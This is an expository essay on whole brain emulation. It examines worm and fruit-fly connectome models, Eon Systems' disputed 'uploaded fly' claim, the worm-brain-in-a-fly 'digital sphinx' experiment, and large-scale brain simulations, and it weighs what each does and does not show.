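This reduces the appeal of emulation as a short cut. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) describes it as a way to copy biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". Mandelbaum thinks that each level of detail a model needs below the neuron undermines this promise. But the evidence from lobsters and mice doesn't show that a copy must be accurate to the molecule. A modeller has to know what dopamine does to each kind of neuron, but not why those effects together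 get a person out of bed. The promise therefore survives in a narrower form, though fulfilling it would take a very long programme of physiology.

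## The worm: a complete wiring diagram without a complete model

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal to emulate first. It is transparent, about a millimetre long, and has 302 neurons by the usual count, each of which biologists can identify from one worm to the next. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, yet nobody has built a model that the field accepts as an emulation. Schons acknowledges that a critic might ask how anyone can hope to emulate a larger brain when decades with the worm's diagram have not produced a convincing digital worm.

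The map took about 15 years. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the job, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The map was a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) added new reconstructions because the map still had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, so a shortage of wiring diagrams is no longer the main obstacle.

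### What the wiring leaves out

A synapse on the map shows that one neuron can affect another, but not how strongly, or whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Biologists can often guess this sign from the genes the two cells use, but the guess may be wrong. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, yet stimulating AFD excites AIY. If the signs of only 100 connections were uncertain, a modeller would have to choose among about 10^30 possible circuits, before considering the strengths of the connections.

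The worm's neurons also differ from integrate-and-fire neurons, which affect their neighbours only when they spike. Most of the worm's neurons apparently don't spike. Their output rises and falls smoothly with voltage, so a change too small to make an integrate-and-fire neuron fire could matter a great deal. A modeller therefore needs to know how much transmitter each cell releases at each voltage. Measuring a cell's electrical properties directly means cutting open an immobilised worm and recording from one or a few cells at a time, and physiologists have done this for only a small part of the nervous system.

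Many signals bypass the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. A peptide can drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor, even where the wiring diagram shows no connection. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes neuropeptides.

Recordings of the living worm could supply some of the missing numbers, but they too are incomplete. Researchers usually make the neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, a sign that the cell is active. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings of about 150 neurons, roughly half of the nervous system, in the head of each of some 60 freely moving worms. Each recording lasted 16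 minutes, at 1.7 images a second. The paper also reports that some neurons change which behaviour they encode as the animal's state changes, so a model fitted to one recording may be wrong about the next.

Even a perfect recording of an undisturbed worm would leave the causes of its neural activity uncertain. Suppose neurons A and B always become active together. A might excite B, B might excite A, or a third neuron might excite both. All three circuits produce the same recording, but only in the first would B become active when an experimenter activates A alone.

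### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports this experiment for most of the worm's head. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light, held the animals still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,427 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,314 pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. That figure is a minimum, because the statistical test was strict and left most pairs unclassified.

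They then built a model from the wiring diagram, using signs estimated from gene activity and standard assumptions about timing, and stimulated the same neurons in the model. Pairs of neurons with strong predicted responses did respond more strongly on average. But the overall fit, measured by R², was below zero, which means the model did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When the researchers adjusted the signs and strengths of the existing connections to match the data, the fit improved but was still poor.

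Signals outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms, though still badly. In 53 pairs of neurons, the response was reliable in normal worms and absent in the mutants. For example, a neuron called RID strongly affects three types of neuron it has no direct connection to, and the effect mostly disappears in the mutants. Besides changing how a circuit responds, as they do in the lobster's stomach, chemicals in the worm also carry messages of their own, sometimes within seconds.

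The wiring still helps predict neural activity. *Connectome-constrained Latent Variable Model of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* reports that a model fitted to recordings with some neurons withheld predicted those neurons' activity significantly better when it was constrained by the connectome. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* addresses the mismatch by fitting a connectome-constrained model to recordings made during stimulation. The worm may also be an extreme case of this mismatch. Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting peptides suit an animal this small, and that they may be slower or weaker over the distances in a mammal's brain.

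### Digital worms

OpenWorm, an open-science collaboration launched in 2011, set out to show how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe a modular design in *OpenWorm*, which lets researchers replace individual parts of the simulation as better data arrive. One module, c302, models the nervous system and can represent neurons as simple points or as branching cells with ion channels. Another, Sibernetic, simulates the body's muscles and soft tissue in a fluid or gel. Few of the worm's ion channels had measured properties, so the modellers used values from similar channels in other species.

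The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body and not back. It therefore cannot respond to the effects of its own movements, and it does not yet learn or find food by smell. The software is still useful as a virtual laboratory. *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries, has them inject current into neurons and cut connections in c302. What the agents discover about c302 is true of real worms only where c302 is accurate.

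In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a model called BAAIWorm to simulate the feedback loop between the worm's nervous system, body and surroundings. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes how the concentration of food around the simulated worm drives its sensory neurons, the network passes signals to 96 muscles, and the muscles bend the body, which pushes against the surrounding fluid. This moves the worm to a place with a different concentration of food, and the cycle repeats. The worm zigzags realistically towards the food. When the researchers removed the synapses or the gap junctions, the network's activity changed and the worm had trouble moving forward.

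The announcement describes a simulation of all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count only 136 modelled neurons. That is 45%, half of what their definition of "whole brain" requires. Zhao's team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the rest by functional group. They used an optimisation program to choose synapse properties so that pairs of neurons would be correlated as they are in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was typically off by about 0.28.

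That is a respectable fit, but many different sets of synapses could achieve it, and the program could not determine which set real worms have. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a model matches a real worm, because researchers have trained a network with a worm's connectome to walk in a simulated fly's body.

Newer models tend to do one thing well. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* combines the complete connectome with feedback from the body, and its simulated worm crawls forwards or backwards when the right neurons are stimulated. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) focuses on the neurons that control crawling direction and reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between forward and reverse.

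*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model treats each neuron's activity as depending on the worm's behaviour and not on the other neurons. This is enough to predict crawling, but the model is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms because it leaves out the interactions between neurons that an emulation has to reproduce.

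### A plan to measure every neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, admire OpenWorm but think it never had a chance of producing a faithful worm, because nobody was doing experiments designed to supply the data it needed. They propose to measure how every neuron's output depends on its inputs and on the animal's state, then connect the results to a simulated body. The work would go roughly as follows:

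1. Breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so that most worms have between one and three such neurons.
2. Use tiny fluid channels to place ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope.
3. Flash the light and record every neuron, at least ten times a second.
4. Identify each neuron by a colour code built into the worms, and pool the results from thousands of animals.
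5. Fit a model that predicts each neuron's output, and test it on stimuli and conditions it has not met.

They tried the idea on a simulated network of 100 neurons. Longer recordings improved the predictions a little, and artificial stimulation improved them much more. But the simulated network was linear, which makes it much easier to work out than a worm's nervous system. For a real worm they estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that they would need 900 recordings of 1,000 seconds each. That is 250 hours, about 15 times what Atanas and colleagues collected, and it would have to cover the whole nervous system.

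Nobody could test every combination of inputs. The worm's 302 neurons form about 45,000 pairs, which is manageable, but 4.5 million groups of three. The model would have to generalise from the combinations tested. Experiments on paralysed worms also cannot show how a neuron behaves while the animal is crawling, although Haspel and colleagues would test the finished model against recordings of moving worms.

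The alternative is to record many undisturbed worms and use machine learning to find patterns in their activity. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from the rate at which more data reduced the errors, that predicting about two minutes ahead would require some 8,400 worms. Such a network's predictions could still rest on correlations that aren't causal, so the case for stimulation seems strong.

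*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid most of this measuring in larger brains. New microscope methods can show which molecules are present at a synapse as well as where the synapse is. If researchers measured both the molecules and the electrical behaviour of enough cells, a program could learn to infer the behaviour from the molecules. It could then supply the parameters for a model of a brain whose activity nobody had recorded. The data to train such a program do not yet exist. Kording and colleagues suggest using the worm to test whether adding molecular detail to the connectome improves predictions.

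There is still no convincing digital worm, but this doesn't show that a worm is impossible to emulate, because modellers have had its wiring for forty years and its measured responses to stimulation for only a few. Their failure does show that a complete wiring diagram isn't enough to build a complete model. A human connectome, even at the hoped-for price of $100 billion, would leave the same gaps in a brain with almost 300 million times as many neurons. Success with the worm also might not carry over to humans, since human neurons, unlike the worm's, mostly communicate by spikes.

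### What a perfect worm could do

If the plan succeeded and a simulated worm matched a real one in every respect, it would crawl, feed, lay eggs, sleep, seek out its preferred temperature and learn to associate a smell with food. Real worms do all this with fewer neurons than a speck of human cortex contains, and researchers are still working out how. In 2026, MIT News reported on a study that traced how the worm's circuits turn an odour into movement towards or away from it.

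But the emulation could not hold a conversation or do a sum, and it would score zero on the tests that Hendrycks and Burnell designed for educated adults. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the worm has no clear counterpart to many of the higher abilities that interest researchers. Running the emulation a thousand times faster would not add those abilities. Even Haspel and colleagues' target leaves out learning at first, because learning takes longer than their experiments last.

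The worm's wiring may not embody a general principle of intelligence that engineers could put to other uses. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm connectomes as fixed artificial networks and trained only a small output stage to perform various tasks. Networks of the same size with randomised wiring often did better. The results varied with the set-up, and the artificial units were far simpler than real neurons, so this doesn't mean that the wiring is bad for a worm. It does suggest that any benefits of the wiring depend on the worm's own cells, body and way of life.

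An emulation has the abilities of its original, so a complete emulation is strong AI in the ability sense only if the original is generally intelligent. Chalmers's argument that emulation leads to AI therefore works for human brains but not for worm brains.

A perfect worm emulation could still be strong AI in the sense of having a mind, as an emulated dog could. But this would be true only if worms feel anything, which is uncertain, and if the right causal organization is enough for feeling.

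## The fruit fly: a whole-brain model in a simulated body

The fruit fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, but a very simple model of its wiring has predicted some of its behaviour surprisingly well. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected that model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The brain model is much better supported than the upload claim, because most of the virtual fly's lifelike movement came from the body.

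### A brain model with one adjustable number

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a running model built from a version of the map with 127,400 neurons. This is 91% of the published total, which meets Zanichelli and colleagues' original definition of "whole brain" but not their stricter 95% rule.

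Every neuron in the model is an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 millivolts and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. Its sign depends on the sending neuron's transmitter, which software predicts from electron microscope images. If more than half of a neuron's synapses appear to release GABA or glutamate, the model treats the neuron as inhibitory. It treats all other neurons as excitatory, including the 7% that appear to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine.

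The 0.275 is the only number Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a particular motor neuron fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other electrical values came from earlier studies of flies.

An arriving spike raises the level towards which the next neuron's voltage is moving by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. This push fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage responds more slowly, so it rises by about 16% of the push. A neuron would need simultaneous spikes at about 160 synapses to rise the 7 millivolts from rest to threshold. If the sending neurons fire 100 times a second, the pushes overlap, and about 50 synapses are enough.

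### From sugar to the proboscis

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a folding mouthpart. This behaviour suits the model because the map includes the taste neurons and motor neurons at both ends of the circuit. The motor neuron that Shiu and colleagues mainly studied, MN9, lifts the largest segment of the proboscis.

To simulate a taste of sugar, they made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire at a chosen rate. The signals spread through the suboesophageal zone, the fly's main taste centre, and reached neurons such as Roundup, which acts directly on the motor neurons. The motor neuron MN9 then fired. Firing the sugar neurons 10 times a second activated 45 neurons in the brain, and firing them 200 times a second activated 455. MN9 responded more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits how real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

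This result depended on the fly's actual connection strengths. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths at random, MN9 responded robustly in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the strengths were correct.

The model also identified most of the neurons involved. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight of them activated MN9. One of the two that didn't, Phantom, inhibits Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup. In a living fly, Phantom probably silences Scapula, which allows Roundup to fire. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress.

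The model's other failure involves Usnea, which seems to depend on a neuropeptide, and the model includes no neuropeptides. When the experimenters blocked, only in Usnea, a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

Some of the model's successes were more impressive because nobody had known the answers. Researchers had suggested that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited extension of the proboscis, except when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate the same neurons in real flies and found both effects. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons make 103 and 78 synapses with the same neuron. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite that neuron, although synapse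 counts alone would suggest that both groups excite it. Recordings confirmed the difference, which apparently arises because the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the target.

### What the 91% and 95% figures count

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions and found that 91% agreed with experiments. The predictions concerned matters such as whether a neuron responds to water, or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to extend its proboscis. Most came from a single screen, in which the experimenters used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for the movement that MN9 controls:

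| | Fly lifted the proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This is probably the source of a claim, in a passage reproduced by Human Progress, that the model predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The paper describes the screen's accuracy only as greater than 90%, and uses the 95% figure for how often altered versions of the model agreed with the original.

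Few neuron types move the proboscis, so always predicting "no lift" would have been right 87% of the time. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that move it, with one false alarm. Its accuracy was 84% on the 58 predictions outside the screen.

These are good results for a model with one fitted number, and they did not depend much on its exact value. Raising or lowering it by 30% reduced the accuracy only to 88% or 85%. The results depended more on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, the screen's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 16%.

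Randi and colleagues tested how well a worm model predicted the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across the head, and it did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. The fly model looks far more successful, but it was tested on yes-or-no predictions about two circuits that biologists already understood fairly well. Shiu and colleagues warn that its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The 91% figure covers feeding and grooming responses, not everything a fly does, and none of the 164 tests involved an animal finding its way around.

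### Training a model to see

In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a network model of the fly's visual system. It had 64 types of neuron, repeated across the field of view to make tens of thousands of cells, and they used the connectome to determine which types connect. They then trained the network on a visual task, which adjusted properties of the neurons and synapses that the connectome does not show. The trained network predicted the activity of real neurons in the fly's motion-detecting system.

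Shiu and colleagues put the number of free parameters in this kind of model at 734, compared with one in their own. Training can supply unmeasured values, but only for a circuit whose task researchers can specify. As with BAAIWorm's synapses, these values may differ from the animal's, so the comparison with recordings is essential. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the network does not represent any particular fly, because its wiring is a template drawn from many copies of the same circuit.

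### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems used both models. Its video showed a fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself and then eating, with a picture of flickering neurons alongside. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company mainly combined brain and body models that others had published. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Brain and body interact in a loop:

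1. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's brain model calculates the response over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few output neurons and converts their activity into commands. The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, a few others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
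4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. Its movement changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

A spike in the brain model takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next neuron, so a signal can cross at most about eight connections before the body responds. Eon Systems acknowledges that this exchange between the brain model and the body may be too slow for some behaviours.

The brain model sends the equivalent of "forward" or "left" to controllers that move the simulated body's legs. These controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. In a living fly, circuits in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, turn such commands into steps. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* puts the cord's neuron count at about 15,000, and Eon's system simulates none of them. More than 1,000 "descending" neurons carry signals from a fly's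 brain to its nerve cord, but Eon's software reads only a handful. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each of those few should affect the body.

Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to predict where the car will go, but if the walking comes from a controller that could already make the body walk, we can learn little about the brain model from how realistic the walking is.

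Vision contributed even less. The engineers fed the visual neuron activity calculated by Lappalainen's model into the brain model, but Eon Systems calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influenced behaviour. Simulated neurons that detect an approaching object can activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the engineers had not given the body an escape behaviour. The virtual fly also cannot learn, and its responses do not change with hunger or mating as a real fly's do.

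*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes replacing the brain model with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown a similar virtual fly doing a comparable task without a connectome. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that the controllers could turn even badly timed signals into smooth steps, and that the simple surroundings may have left the fly only one sensible action at a time.

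The three rules would not reproduce the brain model's internal activity, and Shiu's experiments are independent evidence that some of that activity is realistic. But if a script could have produced the video, the video does not add to that evidence.

### The dispute over the word "upload"

The company's technical account was much more cautious than the announcement two days earlier. In that announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches Shiu's score for the brain without a body. Andregg mentioned limitations, including that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the team had not been able to trace the neurons that move the body from the map.

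Kenneth Hayworth, a connectome researcher who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, supports preserving brains so that people might one day be uploaded, but he said on X that the video and the claim were misleading. He argued that biologists know the fly's wiring and can estimate its transmitters, but still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. Completing that catalogue could take many years, possibly decades.

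Hayworth wrote that in a true upload, all 100,000 or more neurons would behave as they do in a real fly doing the same thing. He accused Eon of trying to take credit for that future achievement to attract investors. He also worried that the publicity would make human uploading seem close, when he expected it to take many decades and perhaps centuries.

Outsiders had little they could check. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the neurobiologist Alexander Bates said that the company had still not explained its 91% figure and that "the fly does not fly". Andregg stood by his claim but said that uploading has different levels and that this was not a perfect replica.

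Grading uploads by accuracy is sensible, and Sandberg and Bostrom also divided emulation into grades. But if any use of a connectome counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was already one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. "Upload" also suggests that a particular animal has been copied. Eon's system combined one fly's brain map with the scanned body of another and a visual circuit that did not belong to any individual fly, so even a much better version would not be a copy of any fly that ever lived.

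Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, prefers to call the system a "digital twin" or "embodied model". He told The Transmitter that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

Andregg also told The Verge that he and his colleagues thought the fly was conscious "in a limited sense" because it could smell, see and taste. The technical account gives no good reason to believe this. Sight is a particularly weak example, since the visual activity barely affected what the fly did. Even if the right causal organization is enough for consciousness, we would still need evidence that this system has it.

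### The nerve cord, and a fly that plays Doom

In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a connectome of a male fly's brain and ventral nerve cord, containing over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus led the ten-year project, with help from Google. Modellers can now follow a signal from the eyes or antennae through the brain and down the cord to the motor neurons. Eon's team, working before this map was available, had to guess the last part of that route.

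Another recent map covers a female fly's brain and nerve cord. With both maps, researchers can compare the sexes and begin to see how much individual flies differ.

Programmers soon used the male connectome to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a project by Alex Wormuth in which each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the game's controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. In a version of Super Mario 64 by Jessica Paquette, Mario jumped around and kept bumping into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* also mentions versions for Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

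Calling a signal "dopamine" can suggest more biology than a model contains. In a real fly, dopamine can strengthen or weaken synapses, which helps the animal learn. In a model like Shiu's, a dopamine neuron only excites its neighbours, and the synapses never change. Stimulating it would therefore produce no learning unless the programmer added a rule for it.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a connectome turning sensations into actions by itself. The Beat Saber version's creator said that it was overtrained on one song, did not work on others and made little use of visual input.

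Other projects put a flexible trained program between the connectome and the controls. If the neurons respond differently to a monster on the left and a monster on the right, the program can learn which button to press for each pattern, even if the connections that created the patterns were arbitrary. Some programmers instead trained the connectome itself, using backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting the connections in an artificial neural network. This adjusts the connection strengths to suit the game, so they may no longer resemble the fly's. Mineault enjoyed these projects but thought that in both cases the connectome was "beside the point".

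Doing badly at a game is also weak evidence that an emulation is inaccurate. Flies did not evolve to play Super Mario, so even a perfect emulation of a fly would probably bump into walls too.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made the same point with a deliberately absurd experiment. They used the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to control a virtual fly:

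1. The fly's body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of its legs and body and how quickly those angles are changing.
2. A fixed random formula mixes the readings and sends them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.
3. The signals spread through a model of the worm's 302 neurons. The numbers of synapses and the transmitters determine the connection strengths, and training does not change them.
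4. An artificial neural network called a decoder reads the worm's motor neurons and sets the turning force at 42 actuators, which move the six legs.
5. The legs move, the sensor readings change, and the loop repeats.

Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts to earn a higher score. The score rose as the virtual legs' movements came closer to those recorded from real flies. After training, the "sphinx" walked very realistically, with lifelike joint angles and leg coordination.

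The result is not evidence of how either animal moves. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The simulated worm neurons pulsed in time with the steps because the moving legs drove the pulses through the sensors, though a viewer might easily have taken the neurons for the source of the rhythm.

Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because all the learning took place in the decoder. They compare their set-up to reservoir computing, the technique Nichele used to test worm connectomes on other tasks. But they did not test a random network, and one of the paper's reviewers asked them to try one or a shuffled connectome. Other reviewers suggested that the worm's wiring might have contributed something, since worms also crawl rhythmically. If a random network walked less well, that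 would support the suggestion, but the sphinx still wouldn't be a model of a fly.

The sphinx differs from Eon's system. Eon's engineers read neurons with known roles in fly behaviour, whereas Brunton's team attached the sensors to the worm's neurons at random. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon Systems says that it chose the links by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. The sphinx therefore doesn't prove that Eon's brain model is meaningless, but it does show that even very realistic walking would not prove the model meaningful.

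### How to test whether the brain model matters

One reviewer asked, in effect, whether Brunton's team could have discovered that something was wrong if they hadn't known the brain came from a worm. They could not have told from watching the sphinx walk, but several other tests might have revealed it.

The simplest test is to replace the connectome and see whether the behaviour changes. In comments to The Transmitter, Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, recommended trying a randomly connected network. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were attached to NeuroMechFly the way Eon's brain model was. Shiu and colleagues had already run a version of this test on the brain model alone. When they shuffled its connection strengths, the motor neuron MN9 almost always failed to respond. That result is more convincing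 than the video because there was no trained component between the wiring and the motor neuron.

Passing the test shows that the wiring matters to the model, but not that the model works as a fly does. To test that, researchers need to make the same change in the model and in living flies, such as silencing one type of neuron, and check whether the same behaviour suffers. Silencing the neurons that Eon's software reads for steering would stop the virtual fly from turning, but only because an engineer had linked those neurons to turning. A neuron several connections upstream would be a better test because nobody set its effect by hand. The researchers would also have to leave any trained decoder unchanged, since retraining might let it compensate for the silenced neurons.

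Another approach is to compare the activity inside the model with recordings from real flies. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. If a whole-brain model developed the same moving patch in the right neurons without being trained to, that would be good evidence that it worked like a fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues report that a similar integrate-and-fire model has reproduced the compass, so this is a realistic test.

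An emulation of one particular fly would have to pass a harder test. Experimenters could teach a fly to avoid an odour, scan its brain and see whether the emulation avoided the odour too. A model that responded to the odour the same way whichever fly was scanned would fail, however well it reproduced flies in general.

Behaviour is stronger evidence when it is more varied. A decoder trained to walk on flat ground may fail if the fly has to climb, court a mate or find its way home, and a reviewer of the sphinx paper suspected that visual navigation would be harder to produce with the worm's wiring. But engineers can also train a network on more behaviours. As long as the trained parts can produce those behaviours, a wider range of abilities shows that the whole system is more capable without showing how much the connectome contributes.

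### Capable without being a copy

An AI system does not need to resemble a brain to be capable. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that Janelia built with Google DeepMind. An artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies controls its body. The virtual fly can walk at different speeds, fly along complex paths and steer by sight. In these respects it is more capable than Eon's fly, although it contains no connectome and is not an emulation.

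The Carboncopies Foundation explains the difference between AI and emulation by imagining a system in a maze. If the goal is AI, the system succeeds by getting through efficiently, whatever happens inside it. An emulation succeeds only if its neurons behave like those of the original. A faithful copy of a fly should be about as likely as the original to take a wrong turn or stop to clean its antennae. Engineers who trained this tendency away would make the copy less accurate, even though it would solve the maze better.

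If strong AI is defined by its abilities, an emulation's faithfulness matters only as a way to get those abilities. A perfect fly emulation could find fruit by smell, learn to avoid a bad odour and court a mate, but like a perfect worm emulation, it would be nowhere near general intelligence.

Faithfulness matters much more for strong AI in the mind sense. Even if a faithful emulation of a fly would feel something, that is no reason to think the sphinx feels what a walking fly feels, because the sphinx copies the fly's steps but not the neural processes that produce them.

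## Mouse- and human-sized simulations: scale without the data

Shiu's fly model has about 127,000 neurons and can predict when a fly will extend its proboscis. Other researchers have run models with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but none of these models can hold a conversation or do a sum.

A brain's abilities depend on which neurons connect, how strongly, and how each one responds, so simulating the right number of neurons was never likely to be enough to reproduce them. Elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people. A large language model has as many connections before training as afterwards, but an untrained one produces gibberish. Nobody has measured more than a tiny part of the connections, their strengths, and the neurons' responses in a mouse or a human.

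### The race for neurons

In 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 100 billion point neurons and almost 10^15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Storing the synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so his program recomputed the connections at every millisecond step, using general rules about the anatomy of the cortex and thalamus. Izhikevich wanted to find out what such a simulation would take, and did not expect one second of activity to teach anyone much about the brain.

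IBM made a bolder claim in 2009, when it announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper about a later simulation, IBM's model had 1.617 billion neurons and ran on 147,456 processors. It ran 643 times slower than real time when its neurons averaged one spike per second, and the slowdown grew in proportion to that rate. At five spikes per second, simulating one second of activity would take about 54 minutes. The paper also lists 0.887 trillion synapses, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, since IBM reported 8.87 trillion.

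Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne and a former partner of IBM, attacked the claim in a letter and sent copies to reporters. One of them ran the story under the headline "Cat Fight Brews Over Cat Brain", according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Markram complained that IBM had modeled neurons as points, without branches or realistic ion channels. His complaint was fair, but more detailed neurons would not have justified the comparison with a cat either. IBM's model matched a cat's cortex in size but could not produce a cat's behavior.

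Markram's own Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 in partnership with IBM, modelled a much smaller piece of brain in much greater detail. Its 2015 reconstruction covered about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons, each with branches and ion channels, and 37 million synapses. A 2024 version had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

Nobody had a connectome of this tissue, so the modellers invented plausible wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues explain how they did it for the later version. They placed each type of cell at the density anatomists had measured, gave the cells shapes copied from real neurons, and put possible synapses wherever the branches of two cells came close enough. They then deleted synapses until the density matched that of real tissue. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a brain is "realistically connected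 in the statistical sense", which is different from having an actual rat's wiring.

The later model did reproduce some experimental results. When the modellers injected current to imitate the movement of a whisker, the neurons responded with realistic timing, and silencing chosen neurons had effects like those in living animals. But as with the worm model BAAIWorm, matching these results does not show that the model has the right synapses. The model also had no body, so it could not move a whisker in response.

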